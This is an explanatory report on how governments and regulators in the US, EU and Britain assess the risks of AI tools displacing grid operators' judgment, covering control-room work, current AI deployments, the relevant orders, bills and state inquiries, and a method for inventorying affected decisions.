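# Government risk assessment of AI systems that replace human judgment in critical infrastructure

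## How a power grid is run and what judgment its operators exercise

When government agencies assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in critical infrastructure, they try to find out what could go wrong when software takes over decisions that trained people used to make. Critical infrastructure means systems such as electricity, water and transport whose failure would seriously harm public safety, security or the economy. Much of the machinery in these systems has run automatically for decades. With AI, a model's output may now also replace the judgment of a person on shift, and nobody can tell whether that makes a failure more or less likely without first knowing what the person was doing.

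Communications, finance, transport, food and water supply all stop or degrade without electricity, according to the *Reliability Primer* (2024) by the staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the reliability of the US grid. The bulk power system consists of the large power plants and high-voltage lines that supply local distribution networks. In North America it is divided into four separate grids. Each behaves much like a single machine, so if a big generator in Kentucky fails, the frequency of the current dips from Miami to Toronto.

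### The work of a control room

People run the grid from control rooms. "Operator" here means the person on shift, who works for a utility or grid company, though several of these companies also have "operator" in their names. The rooms are large and full of screens, according to FERC's *Grid Reliability and the Role of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, and operators coordinate continuously with their counterparts elsewhere. Sixteen reliability coordinators have the widest view of the grid and usually the final authority. Below them, about a hundred balancing authorities match generation to demand within their own areas, and about 174 companies run the local transmission lines.

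Supply has to match demand at every moment, because storing large amounts of electricity is still expensive. The frequency of the alternating current, which should be 60 hertz (cycles per second) in the United States, rises when plants generate more than customers use and falls when they generate less. A large deviation makes generators vibrate and can damage turbine blades. Operators make sure well ahead of time that enough plants will be available to meet the forecast demand, with a reserve in case the forecast is wrong or a plant fails. Wind and solar power have made this harder. As the sun sets on a grid with a lot of solar panels, other sources must make up the loss within a few hours, and the size of the gap depends on weather that operators can't predict exactly.

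Operators must also manage voltage, which depends on reactive power, the part of the power flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields in equipment but does no useful work for the customer. If an area has too little reactive power, its voltage sags, which can damage motors and, past a certain point, lead to a collapse that no one can stop. If it has too much, typically when demand is light, the voltage can exceed what the insulation can withstand. The grid company sets a voltage schedule in advance, and operators switch equipment in and out to keep to it.

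Electricity flows along every available path between generators and customers, so operators cannot simply send power down a chosen line. They can redirect the flows by changing which plants generate or by switching a line out of service. Each line can carry only so much power. Some limits come from heat, and others from the danger that generators at either end will fall out of step with one another.

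The job is unusual because operators must respect these limits for the grid that would remain after a failure. The rule, known as the N-1 criterion, requires the grid to stay within its emergency limits after the unexpected loss of its most important single generator or line. In a hypothetical example, two identical parallel lines carry 600 megawatts from a group of power plants to a city, and each line can carry 500 in an emergency. With 300 on each, both are within their limits, but if lightning knocks one out, the whole 600 shifts to the other, which overloads and may disconnect too. The operator therefore has to reduce the total to 500 while both lines are still working, which usually costs money because it means running more expensive plants nearer the city. After a failure, operators generally have 30 minutes, according to FERC, to return the grid to a condition in which it could survive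 the next-worst loss.

### How operators see the grid

Operators see the grid almost entirely through operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The main system is SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which gathers readings from devices at substations and sends commands back to them. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a report from a US Department of Energy laboratory, describes about 140 primary and backup transmission control centers in the United States, which together collect data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds.

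The readings have gaps and errors. Some places have no instruments because of the cost, communication links drop out, and sensors stick. Choi and colleagues give the example of a line that shows 58 megawatts flowing while both circuit breakers connecting it register as open, so at least one reading must be wrong. To handle these problems, software called a state estimator combines the readings with a model of how the network is connected and calculates the voltages and flows that best fit all of them. Because many readings overlap, a bad one tends to stand out.

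The estimate then feeds another program, contingency analysis, which simulates the loss of important elements and lists the cases where something else would overload. An operator can therefore know about the 600-megawatt problem before lightning strikes. In transmission control rooms, the estimator uses conventional mathematics, not machine learning, and typically runs within 60 seconds. It reaches an answer in around 99.9% of cases, but the answer can still be wrong if the model of the network is out of date. Failures of a state estimator and of alarm software both contributed to the great blackout of August 2003.

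### What runs by itself and what people decide

Much of grid control has always been automatic. Protective relays monitor the current, voltage and temperature of equipment. When a tree touches a line, the relay trips a circuit breaker to disconnect the line, and often reconnects it after a preset delay in case the fault was temporary. If the fault persists, the line stays disconnected until a crew arrives. If the main relays have not cleared a fault within a set time, backup relays disconnect a larger part of the network.

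Automatic responses help keep supply and demand in balance, and the earliest are over before an operator could act. Heavy spinning turbines resist sudden changes of speed, which gives the other controls a moment to act. Governors then sense the change at each generator's shaft and let in more or less steam. Automatic generation control, a central computer that adjusts the output of plants across an area, brings the frequency back towards 60 hertz. If the frequency still falls very low, relays cut off blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid from collapse.

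None of this equipment learns from data. Engineers chose its thresholds and formulas beforehand, so anyone who has the settings can work out what one device will do at a given reading, though thousands of devices acting together may still surprise people.

Operators still make the decisions for which nobody could write such a setting, including which alarms matter. SCADA raises an alarm whenever a value passes its threshold, and the operator has to decide what, if anything, to do about it. Extrapolating from the components in the Texas network, Choi and colleagues estimate that operators there see about 1,000 alarms on an average day and saw more than 100,000 a day, or more than one every second, during the winter storm of February 2021. When alarms come that fast, most result from a few underlying events, which the operator has to identify while new alarms push the old ones off the screen.

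Operators also have to judge whether to believe a forecast. During the same storm, winter demand in Texas peaked at 69 gigawatts, above the 67 planned for in an "extreme" case, according to NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025). (NLR, the National Laboratory of the Rockies, is the new name of the laboratory where Choi works.) An operator who treats the extreme case as a ceiling has no reason to call for more power. One who notices that the weather is outside what the planners considered may call for it early, though this will sometimes turn out to be a waste of money.

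The most serious decision is when to cut off customers. Relays do this automatically when the grid's frequency falls to a set level, but by then the grid is close to collapse, so operators can order cuts earlier. If they act too early, people lose heating in a freeze because of a shortage that might have passed, but waiting too long puts the whole grid at risk. Emergency procedures narrow the choice considerably by setting out steps to take as reserves run down, though someone still has to judge whether the reserve figures on the screen are accurate.

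Choi and colleagues break an operator's reasoning into steps. The operator gathers the data, asks what a reading means and why it is happening, works out what will follow if it continues and how credible that outcome is, finds the procedure that fits, and simulates the options. Other operators then make recommendations, the group agrees on what to do, and the operator gives the instruction and checks whether it worked. In a real emergency, operators reason faster than this list suggests. The report draws on the psychologist Gary Klein, who studied firefighters and found that experienced people mostly recognize a situation as a familiar kind and take the first course of action that seems workable.

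This is judgment in the ordinary sense, because no rule fixed beforehand gives the answer. The operator has partial evidence, some of it false, and must decide how much to believe and which harm to risk, usually under time pressure. The line between judgment and automation is blurry. Whoever chose the frequency at which relays cut off customers also exercised judgment, but did so years earlier at a desk, where colleagues could check the reasoning. Much of an ordinary shift also consists of following procedure. But NLR lists a reluctance to oversimplify and deference to people with specialized knowledge among the habits that keep complex operations safe, and it is hard to see how either could be turned into a relay setting.

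### Where AI is in use

AI in grid control rooms mostly means machine learning, software that derives its rules from examples instead of having an engineer write them. Since 2023 it has also meant language models, like those behind ChatGPT, which produce text in response to requests. Some developers now use these models to build "agents", programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal without a prompt for each one.

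The broadest survey of the industry is already old. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, surveyed 109 participants from 26 countries between late 2022 and early 2023, in the first months of ChatGPT. Of these participants, 58 were system operators (grid companies). CIGRE's summary of the work, *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, highlights five uses for their maturity and the interest they attract: forecasting renewable energy, assessing whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance, managing alarms and reports, inspecting equipment from images, and relieving overloaded lines. The survey grouped applications that companies were using with those they were only considering, so it shows what interested the industry but is a poor guide to what was running. The working group also raised a worry that bears on any risk review, citing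 the World Economic Forum's concern about over-reliance on technology and a shrinking role for human judgment in financial markets, where AI is widespread.

AI is most firmly established in forecasting. Most of the AI tools that energy companies have tried or deployed predict things such as demand or prices, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the grid company for about 90% of the state's demand, describes two live examples in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One predicts how much charge the batteries on the Texas grid will hold, and the other predicts the consumption of large customers that can vary their use. Both update hourly and look ahead two hours, a day and a week. Each averages the results of several different machine-learning models, and another type of model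 adds a forecast for some extreme weather conditions. Staff rely on these forecasts when judging what the grid will need, which is one of the decisions described above, but the tools do not give orders to any equipment.

In August 2025, ERCOT was still developing a machine-learning tool to find errors in market prices. Most pricing anomalies there come from faulty data fed to the software that dispatches power plants, and some could go unnoticed for more than six months under the current rule-based check. ERCOT reports promising early results from the new tool, which would replace that check.

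Outage planning has moved fastest toward using AI. Generators and lines need maintenance, and before any of them goes out of service, someone must check that the grid can do without it that day. In July 2025, Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* reported that the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which is also the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, had begun a pilot with the software company OATI. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by CAISO's Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, explains that the pilot was meant to have language models help manage and coordinate planned maintenance requests. California ISO's *2025 Year in Review* still calls the project a pilot, but Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of an engineering conference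 panel, says it was in production by the summer of 2026.

Khuhro is a senior vice president of OATI, so the figures come from a vendor, though he attributes the results to CAISO. More than 500 new requests for generator outages and 200 for transmission outages arrive each day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time. If those hours cover the day's new requests, each gets three to four minutes. The AI system now reviews more than 500 next-day requests every night in under eight minutes, or less than a second each. It compares them with past outages, checks their effect on the grid model and the market, and flags anomalies in a report for analysts to read in the morning. Other agents answer questions about operating procedures, with citations, and raise alerts as conditions change around critical outages.

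Khuhro says that reviewers keep the final authority and can see the evidence behind each recommendation. He reports that the system saves time, but not how many requests it passed that a reviewer would have stopped. Without that count, an agency could not tell whether the morning report has made reviewers better at their work or only quicker. An audience member at the panel asked how to test for such misses. The advice was to compare the AI with older methods for each use separately, and to keep people in the loop as a second line of defense.

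Alarm handling has lagged behind, although it is probably where operators would most welcome help. Choi and colleagues note that utilities have been asking their control software vendors to solve the alarm flood for over a decade, without much progress. The generative model they propose, which would trace a mass of alarms to the event that caused them, is a research idea. The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the industry, is exploring whether AI can work safely with alarms and operational data at all, in applications that keep the data separate from the model.

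AI assistants that look things up for grid operators are more advanced than those that would advise them on what to do. ISON's *Knowledge Sharing Brief AI in Power Systems* (2024), from a network of grid companies in several countries, describes tools for building custom chatbots that answer staff questions about desk procedures and protocols. Automated support for operating decisions was still at the stage of scoping research. PJM, which coordinates the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, reached a similar view after its own experiments. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes AI's potential as enormous but says it "will not be fully realized overnight".

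Alex Anderson's group at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has since gone further, designing agents that follow the steps a human operator would. They look for overloads, use conventional power-flow software for the physics calculations, and rerun the contingency analysis on any action they recommend. According to Khuhro, Anderson warned the panel that stale data would lead such agents to invalid answers and possibly to cascading failures. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that a manager at Argonne National Laboratory has claimed a new AI model of the grid runs calculations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can, but the figure comes from demonstration projects, not live operation.

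ERCOT's list of potential uses for AI includes language models that would interpret the state of the grid for operators in an emergency and recommend actions such as cutting off customers. In the same document, ERCOT describes these models as supporting tools that need expert oversight because they were trained on little data from the field, lack safety guardrails and are not adapted to physical principles.

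## Who must carry out a risk review and under what authority

Most of what the public knows about AI in control rooms comes from grid companies and their suppliers, who choose what to disclose. An agency has to request any figure they leave out, such as the number of bad requests that OATI's outage tool lets through. A reviewer therefore starts by working out who may request information, from whom, and what happens after a refusal.

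An instruction to write a report does not by itself give an agency the power to compel evidence. If a president orders a department to assess AI in the power sector, the department must comply, but the order doesn't oblige utilities to hand over any records. A state commission that sets a utility's rates can usually compel answers from that utility, but not from utilities in other states, and often not from publicly owned utilities in its own state. It helps to read a review's mandate before its findings, because if utilities took part voluntarily, the absence of a failure from the report is weak evidence that it never happened.

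### Federal orders since 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It required each sector risk management agency, the federal agency that leads on protecting one infrastructure sector, to assess the risks of using AI in that sector within 90 days and at least once a year afterwards. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) quotes the order, which told agencies to consider ways in which AI might make infrastructure "more vulnerable to critical failures, physical attacks, and cyber-attacks". Because the requirement covered failures as well as attacks, it was broad enough to include the loss of human judgment. For example, a forecast that misleads an operator can contribute to a critical failure without any attack.

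The Department of Energy is the sector risk management agency for energy. Its cybersecurity and emergency office, CESER, prepared the assessment with support from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and worked with companies in the sector. The department published a summary on April 29, 2024. The 90-day deadline in late January applied only to the version for the Department of Homeland Security. The U.S. Department of Energy's announcement, *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024), calls the assessment interim. It mentions ten broad sets of AI applications and four categories of risk, only one of which, unintentional failure, can occur without an attacker.

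One application was the control of energy infrastructure. The department called a system AI-assisted if the AI advises a person who acts, and AI-directed if the AI itself acts on the equipment. In a forecast that is now two and a half years old, the department considered it unlikely that AI would soon control such infrastructure autonomously. Even without autonomous control, an AI's recommendation can settle a decision if the person who signs it off has too little time to check it.

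Crichton and colleagues write that, to prepare a June 2024 workshop funded by Microsoft, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology read the reports that several agencies had written under the order. The researchers often could not tell what kind of AI a report was describing, or whether companies were using it, planned to, or might one day. The Department of Energy, for example, had not specified whether its AI-assisted and AI-directed systems would use language models or older kinds of machine learning. The material on water was dated and had little detail. Nobody knew how many organizations in the energy, water and financial sectors used AI, or for what.

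These are serious gaps for a risk assessment, though a department that relies on voluntary participation may not be able to close them. It can convene companies and ask them questions, but it cannot produce a count of systems in use if they don't supply one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found the sector assessments incomplete.

The Department of Energy promised listening sessions for the summer of 2024 and an updated assessment by the end of that year. It is unclear whether the update appeared. On January 20, 2025, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The rescission also ended the annual duty. The new administration told agencies to find actions taken under the order that hindered AI innovation, and to suspend, revise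 or rescind them. The 2024 summary is still a useful record of the department's views at the time, but a reviewer should not cite the order behind it as current authority.

The department is still the sector risk management agency for energy, a role that did not depend on the order. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* describes a program the department now runs, which has three parts: defending energy infrastructure against attackers who use AI, using AI for that defense, and hardening the AI that runs or protects energy systems. The description mentions no updated assessment. Most of the work concerns attackers, although the department also wants the AI in energy systems to be "trustworthy, secure, and resilient". An official could probably justify studying operators' reliance on AI under "trustworthy", but nothing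 in the description requires such a study.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, deals mainly with cyberattacks and does not fill the gap. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to strengthen federal computer systems and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. The Treasury is to form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators.

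Under the order, the National Security Agency will use classified tests to decide which AI models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this part to create a mandatory license or approval for new models. The scheme includes no review of what happens when a grid company puts a model in its control room, where even a model without advanced cyber capabilities could give an operator bad advice about which line to switch.

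The Congressional Research Service sees Executive Order 14409 as part of a continuing shift in federal attention from AI safety to AI security, which means protecting AI from external threats such as cyberattacks. It also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. The order may help an agency reviewing AI in the power sector obtain threat information, and perhaps a security assessment of a model, but it does not direct any agency to ask utilities which decisions they have handed over to AI.

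### The assessment that H.R. 9339 would order

A House bill, H.R. 9339, would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days from enactment to assess the use of AI and high-performance computing on the bulk power system, in consultation with FERC and the organization that sets the system's reliability standards. A report to two congressional committees would be due within a year of enactment. The bill was introduced on June 18, 2026, with cosponsors from both parties, according to AIP's *Affordable Innovation for the Grid Act* (2026), a tracking page by the American Institute of Physics.

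The assessment would cover benefits much more fully than risks. Under the sponsor's June 12 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Affordable Innovation for the Grid Act* (2026), it would address the use of these technologies "to enhance the capacity, reliable operation, and operational efficiency" of the system. The secretary would have to examine whether AI can speed up the studies done before new power plants and large customers are connected, how widely companies already use AI in operations, and what technical, regulatory, cybersecurity or operational limitations hold back adoption. The report would then recommend ways to overcome these limitations and facilitate adoption.

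The draft covers risk only as a limitation on adoption. Suppose the department found that operators stop checking a tool's recommendations after some months of good results. It could list this as an operational limitation, but would then have to recommend how to overcome it. The draft does not forbid a recommendation against adopting the tool for some decisions, but such a recommendation would fit badly with that requirement. The draft also does not require the department to estimate how likely a failure is or how many customers it would affect.

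The draft doesn't require a risk review, but its definition of "reliable operation" could lead the department to conduct one. The definition comes from section 215 of the Federal Power Act, where the term means keeping the system within its limits so that a sudden disturbance or an unexpected failure doesn't lead to instability or cascading outages. A department that took this definition seriously would find it hard to assess whether AI enhances reliable operation without also asking when AI endangers it. But an official could also satisfy the text with a list of promising uses and of rules to relax. If Congress wants a risk review, it would do better to include one in the list of required matters.

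The survey of current applications could be the bill's most useful product, because the 2024 assessment left so much doubt about which applications were in use. The draft sets the department a deadline for the survey but again gives it no new power to make companies answer.

### What FERC and NERC can enforce

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the bulk power system. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, can order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject, and can enforce them with fines that may exceed a million dollars a day for each violation. FERC's regulations also require owners, operators and users of the system to provide the information that FERC and NERC need for this work. This authority does not cover local distribution of electricity.

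The standards mostly concern results and procedures, whatever technology produces them. If a grid company lets a line exceed its limits, it has a compliance problem whether a person or a model chose the flow. Yet a law firm's article on Mondaq (2026), written for companies that own power plants, says it is unclear whether an AI-driven decision would expose a company to the same enforcement as a human one. The article adds that even unintentional violations can bring substantial penalties, and that NERC considers a company's compliance history, cooperation, self-reporting and compliance program. A company that cannot explain why its model made a recommendation will presumably find it harder to show that it had the matter under control. The article offers legal advice to potential clients and cites no case where a regulator has decided the question.

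A reviewer can use NERC's cybersecurity standards to examine an AI system before anything has gone wrong. According to the same article, any system with access to the grid's protected computers must meet strict requirements for access, change management and vulnerability checks. These requirements may be hard to meet if a vendor updates its model every few weeks. An auditor can use the resulting records to find out when a model changed and who approved the change, but not whether the new version gives worse advice.

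These cybersecurity standards are strictest for equipment whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. That may well include a tool that recommends switching actions to an operator during an emergency, but probably not one that reviews the next day's maintenance requests overnight, even though a wrong approval could leave the grid short of a power plant that afternoon. A reviewer should not assume that a tool is harmless just because it falls outside the standards.

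NERC also requires grid companies to staff their real-time desks with NERC-certified operators. The rule ensures that a qualified person is present, but that person may still do little more than accept the software's recommendations. FERC is separately interested in AI that bids in electricity markets. The Mondaq article warns that companies using similar models could face allegations of collusion even if nobody intended it. This is a real enforcement risk, but it concerns prices more than the safe operation of the grid.

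### State inquiries

State utility commissions have authority over local distribution and customer service, which FERC and NERC do not. In 2026, commissions in three states began asking about AI. They differ in how much information they can require from a utility.

Arizona moved first, when Lea Márquez Peterson, one of five members of the Arizona Corporation Commission, opened docket AU-00000A-26-0060 on March 24, 2026. The docket is a formal file in which companies and others can submit information. The commission's announcement, *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026), asks electric, gas and larger water companies how they use AI in their operations, including planning and forecasting, storm response and buying equipment. Priest's *Power play* reports that she wrote to the state's largest utilities the same day about their current and planned uses of AI.

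The docket's title refers to using AI "to More Efficiently and Reliably Deliver Energy and Water to Customers", and the announcement describes exploring how to integrate AI into daily plant operations. The announcement also mentions security, and Márquez Peterson points out that the plants and networks are critical infrastructure. However, a utility could fully answer the published questions without describing any mistakes its AI had made.

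The announcement "requests" this information but sets no deadline or penalty. The commission has stronger powers available. Article 15 of the state constitution allows it to make rules on the service and operations of utilities, a power it invoked in an unrelated dispute over energy rules, according to *ACC to Explore Options After Disapproval of Renewable Energy Standard and Tariff* (2026). The same article allows individual commissioners to inspect a utility's books and compel evidence. Jonathon Hill, a candidate for the commission, has stressed that each commissioner can subpoena the companies the commission regulates, according to *Three of the Arizona Corporation Commission hopefuls push renewable energy*. However, Salt River Project, a public utility that serves much of the Phoenix area, is largely outside the commission's control.

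The commission held its workshop on October 21, 2026, according to a release that Targeted News Service carried the following week. A workshop can reveal problems that no one thought to ask about, but companies choose what to present. A written request for specific records, followed by a subpoena if necessary, would be more useful for a risk review.

On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission voted to order the state's utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The first reports are due within 60 days, by about mid-November, and will cover how utilities use AI and which types they use, such as machine learning or generative AI. The commission plans to use the reports to decide what further rules it needs. Dennis DiBari of the state's Department of Public Service described a possible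 failure or misconfiguration of AI in critical infrastructure as "a new risk category" for the commission to consider.

Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, calls the exercise an audit, which is generous because the utilities will describe their own systems. But unlike a single survey, an inventory every six months lets a reviewer compare reports and see whether a tool has gone from giving advice to issuing commands, provided that the utility describes its tools in enough detail both times.

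In October 2026, Connecticut Attorney General William Tong and Consumer Counsel Claire Coleman, who represents customers, petitioned the state's Public Utilities Regulatory Authority to review utilities' use of AI. Keller (2026), in *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*, reports that they cited statements by the utilities Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools. According to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026), the review would cover each AI system, the level of human oversight and the protocols that govern its use. It would also cover outside vendors, which matters because a utility may know very little about how a model it has bought works.

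Of the three states' published requests, Connecticut's comes closest to asking who makes the decisions. It also has the least legal force so far, because a petition is not binding until the regulator acts on it. An agency elsewhere could sensibly put the content of Connecticut's request into a binding order like New York's.

### Montana's duty to write a policy

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) applies directly to infrastructure under AI control. The governor signed it on April 16, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The act's main purpose, though, is to protect the private ownership and use of computers from government restriction. It allows such restrictions only where the state can show that they are necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

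The Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) applies when a "critical artificial intelligence system" controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility. The company using the system must develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It must do so "after deploying the system", but the section sets no deadline. A plan the company has prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance.

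A policy written after deployment can still be useful, but it cannot inform the decision to deploy. The act names no agency to enforce the duty and sets no penalty for ignoring it. It does not require the company to publish the policy or even send it to the state.

The act's scope is also uncertain. A system counts as critical if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in making one, but the act does not define that term. The act excludes systems for narrow procedural tasks or for preparing an assessment, and most chatbots with an acceptable use policy. A company could argue that the law does not cover a tool that prepares maintenance requests for an analyst, even if the analyst rarely disagrees with it.

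A much stronger earlier text from the Montana Legislature (2025) would have required companies to review and test their policy every year, and to include a fallback that let them keep running the facility without the AI. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* adds that the original bill also required the ability to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators removed that requirement, so a reviewer who relies on early summaries of the bill may wrongly believe that it is still in the law. The act's title adds to the confusion because the version on the legislature's site still shows the struck words about shutdown capabilities next to the words that replaced them.

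### The European Union and Britain

The EU AI Act puts binding duties on companies before they sell or use certain AI systems. Annex III, point 2 classes AI as high-risk when a company intends it as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider of such a system must manage its risks throughout its life, document it, and design it so that people can oversee it. The company that uses it must assign competent people to that oversight and keep logs. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

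Who must carry out a review depends largely on the meaning of "safety component". The explanatory text of the act as adopted in 2024 describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. It gives the monitoring of water pressure as an example and excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. A model that warns of an overloaded transformer seems to fit. A model that schedules power plants is a less clear case, because the grid can't function without a schedule, but a bad schedule can endanger people. Read literally, the explanatory text could exclude some of the systems with the most influence over operations. The act's own definition is wider and includes components whose failure endangers health, safety or property, so a regulator could reasonably decide that these systems are covered.

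Providers of AI systems for critical infrastructure check their own compliance, without an outside body. The act also exempts these systems from the fundamental-rights impact assessment. Public bodies and some private companies must complete this assessment before using other high-risk systems, stating whom the system may harm and how people will oversee it. Providers of the exempt systems must still manage risks, but they sell the same product to many customers and may know little about any one control room. The grid company knows how many people are on shift there at night and how much time they have. Without the exemption, some grid companies would have had to include that knowledge in their own assessments.

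The EU has postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. A European regulator reviewing a control-room tool today therefore has to rely on energy, safety and cybersecurity law. Systems already on the market or in use by the new starting date will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. American generators with operations or customers in Europe may also have to work out whether their systems count as high-risk.

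Great Britain has no equivalent statute. Ofgem, its energy regulator, published guidance in May 2025 on how energy companies should use AI safely, securely, fairly and sustainably. It covers governance, risk management and staff skills, and leaves companies to match their precautions to the risk of each use. The guidance creates no new legal duties, but Ofgem can still enforce license conditions and existing cybersecurity rules. A company that ignored the guidance might have trouble explaining an AI failure that also broke one of those conditions or rules.

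This gives Ofgem flexibility and avoids the argument over what a safety component is. But because the guidance does not require companies to publish their risk assessments, an outsider cannot tell which ones have followed it. The EU act will at least require providers to enter critical-infrastructure systems in a national register.

The table is current as of the end of October 2026. The H.R. 9339 row describes a proposal, and the Connecticut row describes a request that the regulator had not yet granted when the press reported it.

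| Reviewer | Trigger | Scope | Legal force | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Energy, under Executive Order 14110 | President's order of October 2023 | Risks of AI use in the energy sector | Bound the department, not utilities; ended January 2025 | Summary in April 2024 |
| US Department of Energy, under H.R. 9339 | Enactment of the bill | AI's benefits, adoption and obstacles to adoption on the bulk power system | Would bind the department | Report to two congressional committees |
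| FERC and NERC | Audit, self-report or suspected violation | Reliability and cybersecurity standards for the bulk power system | Binding, with fines | Penalty notices, with some security details withheld |
| Arizona Corporation Commission | Commissioner's docket of March 2026 | AI use by regulated electric, gas and larger water companies | Request, with subpoena power in reserve | Docket filings and a workshop |
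| New York Public Service Commission | Commission order of September 2026 | How utilities use AI, and which types | Binding duty to report | Reports to the commission every six months |
| Connecticut Public Utilities Regulatory Authority | Petition of October 2026 | Each AI system, its human oversight, protocols and vendors | None unless the authority acts | Report, if the review goes ahead |
| Company using the AI, in Montana | Deployment of a critical AI system | Critical infrastructure that AI controls in whole or in part | Duty to write a policy; no stated penalty or enforcing agency | None required |
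| Provider of the AI, under the EU AI Act | Sale or use from December 2, 2027 | Safety components in electricity, gas, heating, water, road traffic and digital infrastructure | Binding, with fines | Entry in a national register |
| Energy company, under Ofgem's guidance | Company's decision to use AI | AI in Great Britain's energy sector | Guidance only; license conditions still bind | No duty to publish assessments |

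## Finding where AI has taken over human judgment

New York's order and Connecticut's petition both seek information about the AI systems that utilities use. National Grid, one of the New York utilities, told WXXI News that it would "provide the inventory requested", which will presumably be a list of software. A reviewer needs a list of decisions to find out where AI has taken over from people. For each decision, the reviewer looks for displacement of judgment, where an AI output settles what a person used to decide by their own assessment. Judgment can be displaced even if a person still signs off on the decision.

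### Making an inventory of decisions

One forecast of tomorrow's demand can influence how much reserve a grid company buys, which power plants it starts and which maintenance it allows. A software inventory would list one forecasting tool, although three people may rely on it. Some decisions also draw on several tools at once, and no vendor's description covers the combination. According to WSHU, Connecticut's petition includes questions about specific areas such as customer systems, operations, metering and power plant maintenance, which would at least help a reviewer find the right people to interview.

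Operators' own task lists are a good place to start. NERC's training standard, PER-005, requires grid companies to list the reliability-related tasks that their operators perform in real time, so most control rooms should already have one. The list won't cover decisions that people make the day before, such as approving maintenance. The reviewer has to read the planning procedures and talk to the planners to find those.

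Decisions to take no action are the easiest to overlook. If a tool reads 500 maintenance requests and flags 20, and an analyst looks only at those 20, the tool has in effect approved the other 480. Memorandum M-25-21 (2025), which sets out the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) rules for federal agencies' own use of AI, includes in its account of risk cases where an AI application "silently declines to take an action" and cases where the people involved don't know how far the AI influenced them. An inventory should therefore include decisions to leave something alone, such as not investigating an alarm.

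Next to each decision, the reviewer writes down who made it before the AI was introduced and who makes it now. The best sources are the people who did the job at the time and the old version of the procedure. Sometimes no person made the decision before the AI. For example, the tool ERCOT was developing to find price errors would replace a rule-based check, so it would displace little human judgment unless staff had been catching errors that the rules missed.

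In other cases the AI makes decisions that nobody used to make. An operator who adjusted power flows twice a shift and otherwise kept a comfortable margin may now have a tool that proposes an adjustment every few minutes. The operator no longer chooses the margin, and this change won't be visible in a log of individual actions.

The inventory also needs to describe the conditions under which the operator decides. The reviewer should record how much time passes between the output appearing and the moment the decision has to take effect, in both an average hour and the worst one, and what the operator can see besides the recommendation. Some screens show the readings and the alternatives the software rejected, while others show only an action and a confidence score.

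Finally, the reviewer records who can refuse the AI system's recommendations. An operator may have full authority on paper but have to phone a supervisor, write a justification and answer for the extra fuel cost each time. The reviewer should ask who last refused a recommendation and what happened afterwards. The reviewer should also check whether the action goes ahead if the operator does nothing, as it does in some designs.

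AI tools are often intended partly to speed up decisions. ERCOT expects decision support based on machine learning to help its operators make "more informed and faster decisions during critical moments". Both would be benefits, but an operator might have used the minutes saved to notice that the tool was wrong.

### Comparing the procedure with practice

Written procedures describe how a company wants its people to work, so the reviewer also needs logs of what they actually do. These must show when each recommendation appeared, which screens the operator opened, when and how the operator responded, and what happened on the grid afterwards. The logs should also identify the version of the model and the data it used.

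Many companies may not have such logs. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who believes that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". This is one person's impression, but it suggests that a reviewer should ask for a sample of the logs early. According to Wilden, outputs that no one can audit are also holding back wider use of AI, so utilities have their own reason to keep better logs.

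If the logs don't exist, the reviewer should enter "unknown" in the inventory. Copying the answer from the procedure would present the company's intention as an observed fact.

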